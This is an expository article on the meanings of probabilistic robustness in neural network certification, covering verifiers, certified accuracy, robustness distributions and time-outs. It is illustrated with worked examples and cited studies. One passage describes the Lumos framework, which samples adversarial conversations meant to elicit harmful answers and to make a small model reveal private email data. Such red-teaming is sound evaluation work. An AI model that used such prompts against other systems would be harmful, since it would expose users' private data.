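# Meanings of probabilistic robustness in neural network certification

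## What a robustness certificate says and where probability can enter

A robustness certificate is a proof that no small change to a given input will alter the label a neural network gives it. Interest in such proofs grew in the 2010s, after researchers found that changes too faint for a person to notice can often alter the label an image classifier assigns. "Probabilistic robustness" is a loose name for claims that attach a probability to robustness, such as "this network is robust with probability 0.93". What is treated as random varies between papers, so the same 0.93 can mean quite different things.

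### Classifiers, perturbation balls and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a finite list. A neural network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. A unit is active when it passes its value through and inactive when it outputs zero.

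An input-label pair (x, y) consists of an input and its correct label, and the theory treats it as a draw from some data distribution D. The perturbation ball of x contains every input within distance ε of x, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest change to any single pixel, ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes. With only two pixels, the three balls would be a square, a disc and a diamond, respectively. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a common test allows every pixel to change by up to a tenth of its full range. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that even one of these small grey images can have more than 10^200 neighbours, which is too many to check one at a time.

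An adversarial example is a point in the perturbation ball of x that the network mislabels even though it labels x correctly. The definition requires a correct label at x because of a case that Mu and Lim raise, in which the network mislabels x but labels a neighbour correctly, and it is unclear which of the two points is adversarial. The network is robust at the pair (x, y) if it labels x and every point of the ball as y. It is therefore not robust there if it mislabels x or if an adversarial example exists.

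Robustness at a pair requires the label to be correct, but some authors define robustness without this requirement. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, calls a classifier robust at x if its label stays the same throughout the ball, even if that label is wrong. Under this definition, a network that classifies a 7 and every image in the ball around it as a 1 is robust at that 7. The tutorial considers correctness only when it measures accuracy.

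### What a verifier does

A verifier is an algorithm that takes a network, a pair and a radius and returns "certified" or "not certified". It is sound if it certifies only pairs at which the network is robust. It is complete if, for a correctly labelled x, it returns "not certified" only when an adversarial example exists. An incomplete verifier may return "not certified" at a pair where the network is robust, so that result is only weak evidence that the network is not robust there.

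Most verifiers work with the lead of the correct label, meaning its score minus a rival label's score. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, formulates the problem as minimising this lead over the ball for each rival label. If all these minima are positive, the network is robust at the pair. A procedure that finds them exactly is complete. A procedure that computes only a lower bound on each minimum is still sound, since a positive lower bound guarantees a positive minimum, but it will usually fail to certify some robust pairs.

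A toy network shows how that happens. It takes a single number x as input and has two labels, A and B. A leads B by 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1.5 − |x|. The input to certify is x = 0, with correct label A and radius 1. The smallest lead in the ball is 0.5, at x = ±1, so the network is robust. A fast verifier bounds the two ReLU units separately. Each ranges from 0 to 1 in the ball, so the verifier's lower bound on the lead is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, the verifier returns "not certified". The bound is too low because the two units can never both reach 1 for the same x, and bounding them separately ignores this.

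Splitting the problem into cases recovers it. For x ≥ 0, the second unit outputs zero and the lead is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. For x ≤ 0, the first unit outputs zero and the bound is again 0.5. Both cases are safe, so the verifier can certify the pair.

### Why complete verification is costly

Every ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so a network with n of them has up to 2^n cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced Reluplex, a verifier designed to delay splitting the problem into these cases for as long as possible. They ran it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units and so, at worst, about 2 × 10^90 cases. Reluplex still proved several properties of these networks, because many of the units did not affect the property being checked.

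Katz and colleagues argued that verifying properties of ReLU networks in general is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every problem of this kind in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

The original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an offending input and running the network on it, but they did not show that such an input has a reasonably short description, and a real number may need infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are active. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming can quickly determine whether an offending input exists. They also showed that the problem stays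 NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

The NP-complete problem is deciding whether an adversarial input exists. Robustness is the opposite claim, that no point in the ball is adversarial, and Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, places it in the complementary class co-NP for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls. One adversarial example is enough to refute robustness, whereas a proof may have to go through a great many cases. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives the sharper result that the general problem, with linear constraints on inputs and outputs, is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. The same paper reports Soltanalian's finding that adding random noise to every weight does not make exact verification easy, even on average over the noise, unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false.

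Incomplete verifiers are therefore appealing, because they compute a lower bound on the lead in polynomial time. One of the least computationally demanding methods uses networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Brau and colleagues give the certified radius for ℓ2 distance as the lead over the runner-up divided by √2·L. With a lead of 0.6 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.42. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.7, the network is robust at radius 0.5, but this certificate cannot show it. Some looseness of this kind is unavoidable. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius a complete verifier would certify.

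These are worst-case results, and actual tools do better than the results might suggest. VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which each task consists of a network, a property (often robustness around one input) and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the winner settled 2,575 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. A tool scores nothing on a task if it runs out of time or answers "unknown", and much of the trouble with probability starts with this third outcome.

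Even when an algorithm is sound, bugs in its implementation can produce wrong results. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 55 of them from one tool. Such errors are hard to catch because the organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. One set of tasks avoids this problem by encoding random logic formulas as ReLU networks. The proposer already knows which formulas have a solution, and therefore which verdicts are correct.

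### A statement that is true or false

Now fix the network h, the pair (x, y) and the radius ε. Robustness at the pair is the statement

h(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The claim in a robustness certificate contains no probability, and it was already true or false before anyone ran a verifier. Similarly, someone who doesn't know whether a particular 400-digit number is prime can bet on the answer, but the number is still either prime or not. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) criticizes yes-or-no results as "a binary measure of robustness with limited informativeness" and proposes a statistical measure instead.

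The network must be fixed down to its arithmetic. The organisers of the 2025 competition discovered that rounding could make the same counterexample produce different outputs on different hardware. For the next edition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) prescribes one reference set-up. Under its rules, a counterexample whose output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns full points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof. Rounding does not introduce chance, at least when each set-up computes the same output every time, because two set-ups that round differently compute two slightly different functions, and robustness is true or false for each.

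So a claim that a network is "robust with probability 0.93" makes sense only if something else varies or is at least unknown to the speaker. The literature contains four candidates.

- The pair: draw (x, y) from D, and ask how likely it is that the network is robust, or that the verifier certifies it, at the pair drawn.
- The outcome as far as anyone knows it: keep the pair fixed, and ask how likely it is, given what an unfinished verification has established, that the answer will be "certified".
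- The verifier's own samples: if the verifier makes random draws while it runs, another run on the same pair might end differently, and an error rate α limits the chance that it certifies what it should not.
- The perturbation: draw x′ at random from the ball, and ask how often the network mislabels it, perhaps accepting any share up to a tolerance κ.

Pairs, samples and perturbations can be drawn repeatedly and counted. In an unfinished verification, however, the pair is fixed, and the probability describes someone's knowledge about it.

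Estimates made by counting draws usually come with a binomial confidence interval. If k of n independent draws succeed, each with the same unknown probability p, a method for computing a 95% confidence interval turns n and k into lower and upper limits that will enclose p in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole experiment, whatever p is. For 20 successes in 100 draws, the popular Agresti–Coull method adds roughly two successes and two failures to the count, which gives an interval of 0.211 ± 0.078, or about 0.13 to 0.29. The 95% describes the method rather than this particular interval, because p is a fixed number that either lies between 0.13 and 0.29 or doesn't, much as a network is or isn't robust at a given pair. The Agresti–Coull method is also only approximate, and Mu and Lim warn that it can be inaccurate for small samples or when p is close to 0 or 1. They prefer to calculate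 with the binomial distribution exactly.

### A running example and two ways of choosing the random variable

An example with invented numbers makes the candidates easier to tell apart. Suppose we have a network, a radius ε and 1,000 test pairs drawn independently from D. We run a sound but incomplete verifier on each pair, and also an attack, which searches for adversarial examples for a limited number of steps.

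| What happened at the pair | Pairs | Is the network robust there? |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier certified it | 450 | Yes |
| The network mislabelled x, or the attack succeeded | 350 | No |
| Undecided: neither a certificate nor an adversarial example | 200 | Yes or no, but nobody knows which |

The network is robust at between 450 and 650 of the pairs. The exact number is fixed, and it is unknown only because 200 pairs are undecided.

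Mu and Lim distinguish two ways of choosing the random variable here, having found the term "probabilistic robustness" ambiguous when authors apply it to deterministic certificates. Their notation starts from c_DC, a certification condition. This is any condition that a verifier can establish and that guarantees robustness at the pair. If c_DC holds, the network is robust there; if it fails, nothing follows. The first way takes the pair as random and asks for

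P(c_DC(x, y)), with (x, y) drawn from D.

The full expression also lists the norm, the radius and the network, which all stay fixed. For each particular pair, c_DC is either true or false, and the probability comes entirely from not knowing which pair will be drawn. Mu and Lim think people often overlook this because the published figure is the share of test pairs that a verifier certified, which looks like a plain score. That share is an estimate of the probability above, and in the example it is 450 out of 1,000.

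The second way holds the pair fixed and treats c_DC itself as random:

P(c_DC | c_known), for one given pair (x, y).

Here c_known stands for whatever an unfinished verification has already established about that pair, for example that the verifier has closed 40 of 64 cases without finding a negative lead. For the expression to leave anything uncertain, c_DC has to mean the answer the verification would reach if it continued, since a verifier that has stopped has already given its answer. Mu and Lim say that this second reading applies within the neighbourhood of one given input and not across samples. They then set it aside and build on the first reading to develop their own measure, tower robustness, which averages over both pairs and perturbations.

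The first expression concerns the next pair that D will produce, about which nobody has any information yet. The second concerns a specific pair among the 1,000 already drawn, such as undecided pair number 731, for which the verifier has a partial proof. This second probability is 1 for a pair that the verifier has certified and 0 for a pair that the network mislabels or the attack has broken. It can take a value in between only for the 200 undecided pairs.

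## Probability over input-label pairs

P(certified) is short for P(c_DC(x, y)), the probability that the verifier will certify a random pair from D. The verifier's time limit also has to stay fixed, because extra time can turn some undecided pairs into certified ones. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of, say, handwritten digits, so researchers estimate P(certified) from a test set instead of calculating it directly.

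### Certified accuracy as an estimate

Certified accuracy is the average score on a test set when each pair scores 1 if the verifier certifies it and 0 otherwise. The expected value of each score is the probability of scoring 1, which is P(certified), so the average has the same expected value. Certified accuracy is therefore an unbiased estimate of P(certified), meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many new test sets. Mu and Lim point out that ordinary accuracy likewise estimates the probability that the network labels a random input correctly.

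The average over a single test set can still differ noticeably from p. If the n pairs are independent, the standard deviation of the average is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the running example, the verifier certified 450 of 1,000 pairs, so the estimated standard deviation is √(0.45 × 0.55/1000) ≈ 0.016. A 95% interval of about two standard deviations on each side runs from about 42% to 48%. Four times as many pairs would halve its width.

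Together, the 450 certificates support a probabilistic statement about an unseen input. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) correctly objects that averaging local certificates over a dataset only estimates robustness across all inputs, with no deterministic guarantee. The interval still bounds the estimate's likely error, provided that new inputs come from the same distribution as the test set.

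### Bounds on the probability of robustness

Most users care about P(robust), the probability that the network is robust at a random pair, whether or not a verifier can prove it. Certified accuracy bounds it from below. An attack bounds it from above through P(no attack found), the probability that the network labels x correctly and the attack fails to find an adversarial example. A sound verifier certifies only robust pairs, and at a robust pair there is nothing for an attack to find. An event can never be more probable than another event that it implies, so

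P(certified) ≤ P(robust) ≤ P(no attack found).

In the running example, the certified share is 45% and the share with no attack found is 65%, because the attack also failed on the 200 undecided pairs. A statement about D must allow for sampling error. The 95% interval for P(no attack found) is about 62% to 68%. Its upper end and the lower end of the interval for P(certified) bound P(robust) between about 42% and 68%. Each bound fails in about 2.5% of repeated samples, so both hold in at least about 95%.

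A larger test set would barely narrow this range. With 100,000 pairs, the sampling error would shrink to about 0.3 percentage points, but closing the 20-point gap between the two shares would take a better verifier or a stronger attack. Mu and Lim note that the gap is often substantial in practice and that few models make real progress on both shares. They also warn against ranking networks by attack results, which depend on the attack and can overstate the robustness of a network trained against a similar one. Rankings by certified accuracy can also mislead, because some kinds of network are much easier to verify than others. A second network with 50% of pairs certified and 55% unbroken might be more or less robust than the one in the example.

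### What the number promises for a new input

Before anyone runs the verifier on a new pair from D, there is a chance of about 45% that it will certify the pair, and at least that chance that the network is robust there. Running the verifier makes the 45% out of date. If the verifier certifies the pair, the network is robust there for certain. If it doesn't, the probability of robustness becomes

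P(robust | not certified) = (P(robust) − P(certified)) / (1 − P(certified)).

If we treat the sample shares as the true probabilities, this lies between 0 and 0.20/0.55 ≈ 0.36. If an attack also fails, the pair is undecided, and certified accuracy does not determine how likely such a pair is to be robust.

A deployed network receives inputs without their correct labels, so the verifier can prove only that the network's own label stays the same throughout the ball, which is how Brau and colleagues define robustness. If the network mislabelled 60 of the 1,000 test inputs, and the verifier could prove the wrong label constant around 10 of these, then without the correct labels it would have issued 460 certificates, 450 of them for a correct label. Because the correct label is still unknown after a successful verification, someone who receives such a certificate for a new input can be only about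 98% sure that the network's label is right.

These figures all assume that the new pair comes from D. Mu and Lim remark that the MNIST digits are an unbiased sample only if D is the handwriting of American employees and high-school students. Suppose that half of the digits from D are neat and half are messy, and that the verifier certifies 60% of the neat ones and 30% of the messy ones, or 45% overall. If a customer's digits are 80% messy, the certified share falls to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%. P(certified) can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two. Here the distance is 0.3, so the bound allows a drop of 30 percentage points, while the actual drop is 9. The distance is also hard to measure for images.

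Certified accuracy accounts for an attacker who picks the worst perturbation of an input drawn from D, but not for one who also chooses the input. In the running example, the network mislabelled x or the attack succeeded at 35% of the pairs, so an attacker who looks through ten random inputs will find at least one such pair with probability 1 − 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.99.

The estimate also becomes biased if developers use the test pairs to tune the network. Suppose a team trains 20 networks, each with a true P(certified) of 45%, tests them all on the same 1,000 pairs and publishes the best result. If the 20 results varied independently, the best would be about 48% on average, but the next input would still have only a 45% chance of a certificate. To avoid this, the team can choose a network using one set of pairs and measure its certified accuracy on a fresh set.

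### How robustness varies across inputs

Certified accuracy describes a network at one radius. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied the whole range of radii by estimating a critical ε for each input, the largest radius at which the network is still robust on that input. For any radius, such as 0.02, the share of inputs whose critical ε is at least that large is the share on which the network is robust at that radius.

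They took 12 conventionally trained ReLU networks for MNIST, with test accuracies from 75.7% to 99.6%, and the first 100 training images and first 100 test images. For each network they kept only the images it labelled correctly, which left 2,301 combinations of network and image. A complete verifier searched a grid of 200 ℓ∞ radii from 0.001 to 0.399, with an hour of processor time for each query. If it proved robustness at 0.003 and found an adversarial example at 0.005, they recorded 0.003. Time-outs and other failures left a wider gap between the two radii in only 61 of the 2,301 cases.

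Which network was more robust depended on the radius. On the training images, one network was robust at 100% of its correctly labelled inputs at radius 0.012, compared with 93% for another. At radius 0.04, the figures were 49% for the first network and 66% for the second. Someone who compared them only at 0.012, a radius that many studies use, would have picked the network that does worse against larger changes.

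For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the critical ε values follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, most inputs have fairly small critical values and a few have much larger ones. For example, if the median were 0.04 and the natural logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.5, the network would be robust at 92% of inputs at radius 0.02, 50% at 0.04 and 8% at 0.08. If the distribution were reliably log-normal, a modest number of inputs would be enough to estimate the share of robust inputs at every radius. Bosman and colleagues hope to use this to avoid evaluations that need a lot of computation.

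The evidence for that is weak. With about 96 images per network, the test rejects a proposed curve only if it differs from the observed shares by around 14 percentage points at some radius. Bosman and colleagues also found no significant difference between training and test images, but with samples of this size a difference of nearly 20 percentage points could go undetected. The log-normal shape did not fit most of the adversarially trained networks, whose training included adversarial examples, or in general the convolutional networks they tried. For harder image collections, complete verification required too much computation to give dependable distributions.

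Fragility also depends on the network, so an image that is easy to attack on one network may be quite safe on another. The rank correlation between the critical values of two networks on the same test images averaged 0.39, where 1 would mean that both networks ranked the images in the same order.

### A ceiling from overlapping classes

Some of the shortfall from 100% may come from the data rather than the network or the verifier. If two inputs with different correct labels lie less than 2ε apart, their ε-balls overlap. The network can give each point in the overlap only one label, so it cannot be robust at both inputs. Classes this close together therefore limit both P(robust) and P(certified) for every possible network.

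Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to calculate this limit. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero when some inputs are ambiguous. If a blurred photograph shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over D, the Bayes error is

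β = E[1 − maxₖ P(y = k | x)].

Robustness in effect makes each input share its label with its whole ball. Zhang and Sun model this by blurring D, which means moving each x to a random point in its ball while keeping its label. They prove that blurring can never lower the Bayes error. For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, with label A below 0.5 and label B above, and let ε = 0.05. The Bayes error starts at zero, and blurring raises it to 2.5% by mixing the labels between 0.45 and 0.55. Robustness fails on a larger share of inputs, since a network that changes its label at 0.5 is not robust anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, which is 10% of the inputs. Moving that boundary does not help, so no network can be robust at more than 90% of pairs.

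For the general case, Zhang and Sun's upper limit on certified accuracy is 100% minus the sum of two losses. The first is the share of inputs within ε of a point where the most likely label under the blurred distribution changes. The second is the probability that an input lies outside that region and its most likely label is wrong.

On Moons, a synthetic two-dimensional problem with two classes, Zhang and Sun put the ceiling at 85.72% for ℓ∞ radius 0.15. A network they trained to be certifiable reached 84.24%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the ceiling at radius 2/255 was 67.49%. They report that published methods had improved from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which would leave little room for further improvement.

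The CIFAR-10 figure depends on an estimate of how images are distributed. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around every known image and can create overlap between classes that the real data lack. Other researchers have argued that the classes in real image collections are well separated. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, and that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images disagreed about more than a third of them.

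Their results for Chan, another synthetic two-class dataset, reveal a more serious problem. Their certified training reached only 32.35% there, and they report that their ceilings were 1.5 to 7.1 points above what it achieved, so the ceiling for Chan is below 40%. Yet a network that ignores its input and always returns the more common label is robust at at least half of all pairs, at any radius. The calculated figure therefore can't be a limit on every classifier. The formula assumes that the network changes its label exactly where the blurred distribution does, but a network may do better by not separating the classes in an intricate region. The overlap argument still shows that close classes impose some limit, but 67.49% is best read as a rough estimate that a future network might exceed.

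### Global definitions over inputs

Certified accuracy averages over random pairs but considers the worst point in each ball. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw both points from D instead. They have settings without an attacker in mind, where a failure at some very unlikely neighbour may be acceptable. They call a network probabilistically robust if

P(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖ given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − η,

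where x and x′ are independent draws from D, f(x) is the list of scores that the network computes, k limits how fast the scores may change, and η is the share of exceptions that the definition allows.

This definition doesn't use correct labels. It also doesn't guarantee a constant label, because a small change in the scores can change the label when two of them are nearly tied. Two photographs drawn independently from D are almost never within a small ε of each other, so the condition ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε limits the probability to rare pairs of very similar images. The probability may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a camera adds noise to a single photograph.

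To check the property, Mangal and colleagues propose joining two copies of the network, so that one input to the joined network is a pair of inputs to the original. Abstract interpretation, a way of over-approximating what a program can do, then works backwards from the violations and encloses every violating pair in a set of polyhedra. All pairs outside these regions satisfy the condition, so the algorithm samples inside them, discards pairs that are too far apart and weights the rest by their probability under D. Mangal and colleagues had not yet evaluated the algorithm when they published it, and it needs D as an input. They suggest using a standard distribution if D is unknown, but the resulting probability then applies to that distribution and not to D.

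Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, need only a sample from D. For each sampled input they record the network's confidence in its label and the distance to the nearest input with a different label, as measured by an attack or a verifier. They then want to show that

P(distance < r given that confidence ≥ t) < η

for a radius r and a confidence threshold t. The restriction to confident answers is there because a network that was robust at every possible input would have to give them all the same label.

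If a sample contains no counterexamples, meaning inputs with confidence of at least t and distance below r, then counterexamples are probably rare. For r and t fixed in advance, if counterexamples had probability 0.0001, the chance of missing them in n draws would be 0.9999ⁿ, which drops below 1% after about 46,000 draws. Blohm and colleagues want a guarantee that covers every r and t at once, so that a user can look at the sample first and then read off a radius for each level of confidence. The sample must then contain a counterexample for every combination of r and t whose counterexamples have a probability of at least 0.0001. Such a sample is called an ε-net, and a theorem from learning theory gives the number of draws that will very probably produce one.

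In one of the paper's set-ups this number is 989,534, roughly twenty times as many as for a single combination, and it does not depend on the size of the images or the network. If at least 1% of inputs reach confidence t, the probability of a counterexample among those inputs is below 0.0001/0.01 = 1%. "Approximately" in the paper's title refers to these counterexamples, and "probably" to the 1% chance that the sample was misleading.

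The experiments covered 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest with more than nine million parameters. In 211 of 230 runs, the guarantee was consistent with what Blohm and colleagues measured on unseen test images. They suspect most of the failures came from the sampling, because they had imitated fresh draws from D by adding random noise to existing images. Their theorem for shifted distributions states that if the sampled distribution is at total variation distance Λ from D, the bound rises from η′/p to (η′ + Λ)/(p − Λ), where η′ is 0.0001 and p is 0.01 in the example above. A distance of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to about 12%, and a distance of 0.005 raises it above 100%, where it no longer guarantees anything.

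The certificate also depends on how distance is measured. An attack may miss the nearest differently labelled input and so overestimate the distance, which means a certificate based on an attack covers only what that attack can find. Blohm and colleagues also used a sound verifier, which gives lower bounds on the true distance. For those runs they settled for 31,635 images and a bound of 5%.

### Prompts as the random draw

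The same kind of estimate works for language models, for which the usual verifiers are far too slow. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. In one example, each node of a graph is a question meant to elicit harmful answers, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. The program draws a random path through the graph and asks the model the questions in order, as a conversation. Each conversation is one sample, and the recorded outcome is whether the model gave a harmful answer at any point.

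Lumos uses the number of acceptable outcomes, k, in N independent draws to compute a confidence interval for the probability of an acceptable outcome. It can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution. If a model gave no safe answers to 36 independent prompts, the 95% interval would run from 0 to just under 10%. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Qwen-VL, a model that handles images and text, on driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, and report with high confidence that at most 10% of its answers would be safe.

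These tests use no perturbation ball and no proof about any single prompt. Another experiment in *Lumos* comes closer to certified accuracy because it combines random prompts with a deterministic verifier called Beaver. For each prompt, Beaver derives guarantees that cover all the answers the model might generate, and statistics then extend the result to the distribution of prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. That figure applies to the adversarial prompts their program generates. The draws are independent because the program defines the distribution, but ordinary users may write very different prompts and see leaks much less often.

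## Probability of the outcome when verification is incomplete

The running example left 200 pairs undecided, including pair 731. The verifier stopped before reaching an answer on this pair, but its partial results still provide some information. Mu and Lim write the probability that the pair would receive a certificate, given this information, as P(c_DC | c_known). They define this quantity but give no method for estimating it. A user who wants a number has to estimate it another way, most simply from other undecided pairs.

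### What c_known may contain

Suppose the verifier has shown that the correct label's lead at pair 731 never drops below −0.05 in the ball, and the attack has failed, with 0.10 the smallest lead at any point it tried. The true minimum lies between −0.05 and 0.10, and the network is robust if it is positive. Two-thirds of this range is positive, but using that fraction as the probability of robustness assumes that every value in the range is equally likely. There is no particular reason to assume this, since the verifier's bound may be much looser than the attack's.

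A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the attack usually finds adversarial examples where they exist. If half of a group of correctly labelled pairs are robust, and the attack finds an adversarial example for 80% of the others, a failure raises the probability of robustness from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83. Running the same attack again would add less evidence, because it tends to fail on the same pairs.

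c_known may also include how long the verifier has run and which branches it has closed, meaning the cases in which it has proved the lead positive. If it has closed 40 of 64 branches, the outcome depends on the other 24. If each of these had a 99% chance of closing, independently of the rest, all 24 would close with probability 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79. With a 90% chance each, the result would be only 0.08. Even this is a rough guide, because branches of the same ball tend to resemble each other and so to succeed or fail together.

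### A certificate and robustness are different events

The expression P(c_DC | c_known) is easy to misread as the probability that the network is robust at the pair. A sound verifier certifies only robust pairs, so

P(certificate | c_known) ≤ P(robust | c_known).

The probability that the verifier certifies robustness equals the probability that the network is robust if the verifier is complete and runs until it has an answer. Otherwise, the first probability can be 0 when the second is 1. In the toy network with lead 1.5 − |x|, the fast verifier always computes the bound −0.5, so it never certifies the pair, although the network is robust there.

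The same thing happens in larger networks. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built verification problems whose answers they knew in advance. One of their designs, which resembles the toy network, contains pairs of ReLU units. Each unit in a pair can be inactive somewhere in the ball, but never both at the same point. A verifier that treats the units separately has to allow for the impossible case in which both output zero. The network was robust in all 14 problems of this kind. With ten minutes per problem, the verifier PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. The chance of a certificate therefore depends on the tool and the time limit, so anyone who quotes it has to name both.

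Elapsed time can also affect the two probabilities differently. In another experiment, Troxell and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 100 pairs, five for each of 20 settings, using networks whose units raise their input to a power. The network was probably robust at all 100 pairs, because a numerical search had found no point in the ball where the label changes. The verifier certified 89 pairs and reached its 300-second limit on the other 11. In each setting, the certified runs together took less than 46 seconds, so every run still going after 46 seconds ended in a time-out. On this evidence, a certificate becomes very unlikely after the first minute, but the pair may be just as likely to be robust as before.

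### What the probability can mean

Suppose someone gives a 0.6 probability that the network is robust at pair 731. This may be a degree of belief, meaning they would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. It may also be a frequency, meaning the network is robust at 60% of the pairs that resemble this one in the respects recorded in c_known.

An obvious objection is that robustness at a given pair is a mathematical fact, so its probability can only be 0 or 1. The usual axioms of probability support this, because they give probability 1 to anything that follows logically from what is known. The network's known weights already determine whether it is robust, so someone who obeyed the axioms perfectly would have to finish the verification before naming a probability.

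People can condition a probability only on what they have worked out so far. About 1 in 920 of all 400-digit numbers are prime. The share is about 1 in 460 among the odd ones, and about 1 in 245 among those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Someone who knows only that these three divisors fail for a particular number can reasonably put the chance that it is prime at 1 in 245, and can revise this after trying 7. Each figure is the share of primes among the numbers that pass the same tests, not a property of the number itself. For an undecided pair, c_known takes the place of the list of divisors tried.

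Engineers who assess safety-critical software have used a similar probability. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012) considers a complicated main program with a backup simple enough that it may have no faults. The finished backup either has a fault or doesn't, but its probability of being faulty can still describe how often a comparable development process would produce a faulty program. If the main program fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being faulty, both fail on a random demand with probability at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The probabilities can be multiplied because, given both figures, whether the backup has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives.

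Both readings leave some choice about what counts as a similar case. Pair 731 can be grouped with all undecided pairs, with undecided pairs that have a bound of −0.05, or with undecided pairs whose image is a 7, and the share of robust pairs may differ between these groups. A degree of belief can at least be checked against frequencies. If someone assigns 0.6 to many pairs, a complete verifier should eventually find the network robust at about 60% of them.

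### Estimating it from a random sample

Undecided pairs are easier to sample than development processes. Suppose we pick 50 of the 200 undecided pairs at random and run a complete verifier on each until it finishes, which may take days. It proves the network robust at 30 and finds adversarial examples at the other 20. The estimated probability of robustness for an undecided pair is 30/50 = 0.6, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.45 to 0.74. The estimated share of robust pairs in the whole test set is

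0.45 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.57.

Before this experiment, P(robust) could lie between about 42% and 68%. A 95% interval is now roughly 53% to 61%, including the sampling error from both the 1,000 test pairs and the 50 further long runs. These runs removed more than half of the uncertainty without settling the other 150 pairs.

The estimate of 0.6 applies to a random undecided pair, and other information in c_known can refine it. Suppose 25 of the 50 pairs had a lower bound above −0.1, and the network was robust at 21 of these but at only 9 of the other 25. Pair 731 has a lower bound of −0.05, so its estimate would be 21/25 = 0.84. This estimate is less precise because it uses fewer pairs, and its interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.95.

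The pairs must be chosen at random. Suppose someone instead runs the complete verifier on all 200 undecided pairs for an hour each, and it finishes 50 of them, again with 30 robust. The calculation would be the same, but these are the 50 easiest pairs and may not resemble the rest. The robust share of the undecided pairs is 15% if the network is robust at none of the other 150, and 90% if it is robust at all of them. The robust share of the whole test set could then be anywhere from 48% to 63%.

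The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Troxell and colleagues observe that attacks often expose non-robust pairs quickly, whereas proving robustness can take a long time. Slow pairs would then be robust more often than fast ones. But the attack has already removed the easily broken pairs from this group, and a robust pair with a large lead may also finish quickly. It is safer to choose the 50 pairs first and give them as much time as they need. If 5 still time out and the network is robust at 27 of the other 45, the share in the sample lies between 27/50 = 0.54 and 32/50 = 0.64.

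### How published rates treat time-outs

Most evaluations don't take such a sample. They adopt a rule for undecided cases, and every rule amounts to an assumption about how many of them are robust. In the running example, the rules give these results:

| Treatment of the 200 undecided pairs | Share of them taken to be robust | Reported share of robust pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not robust | 0% | 45% |
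| Leave them out | 56% | 56% |
| Use the random sample of 50 | 60% | 57% |
| Count them as robust | 100% | 65% |

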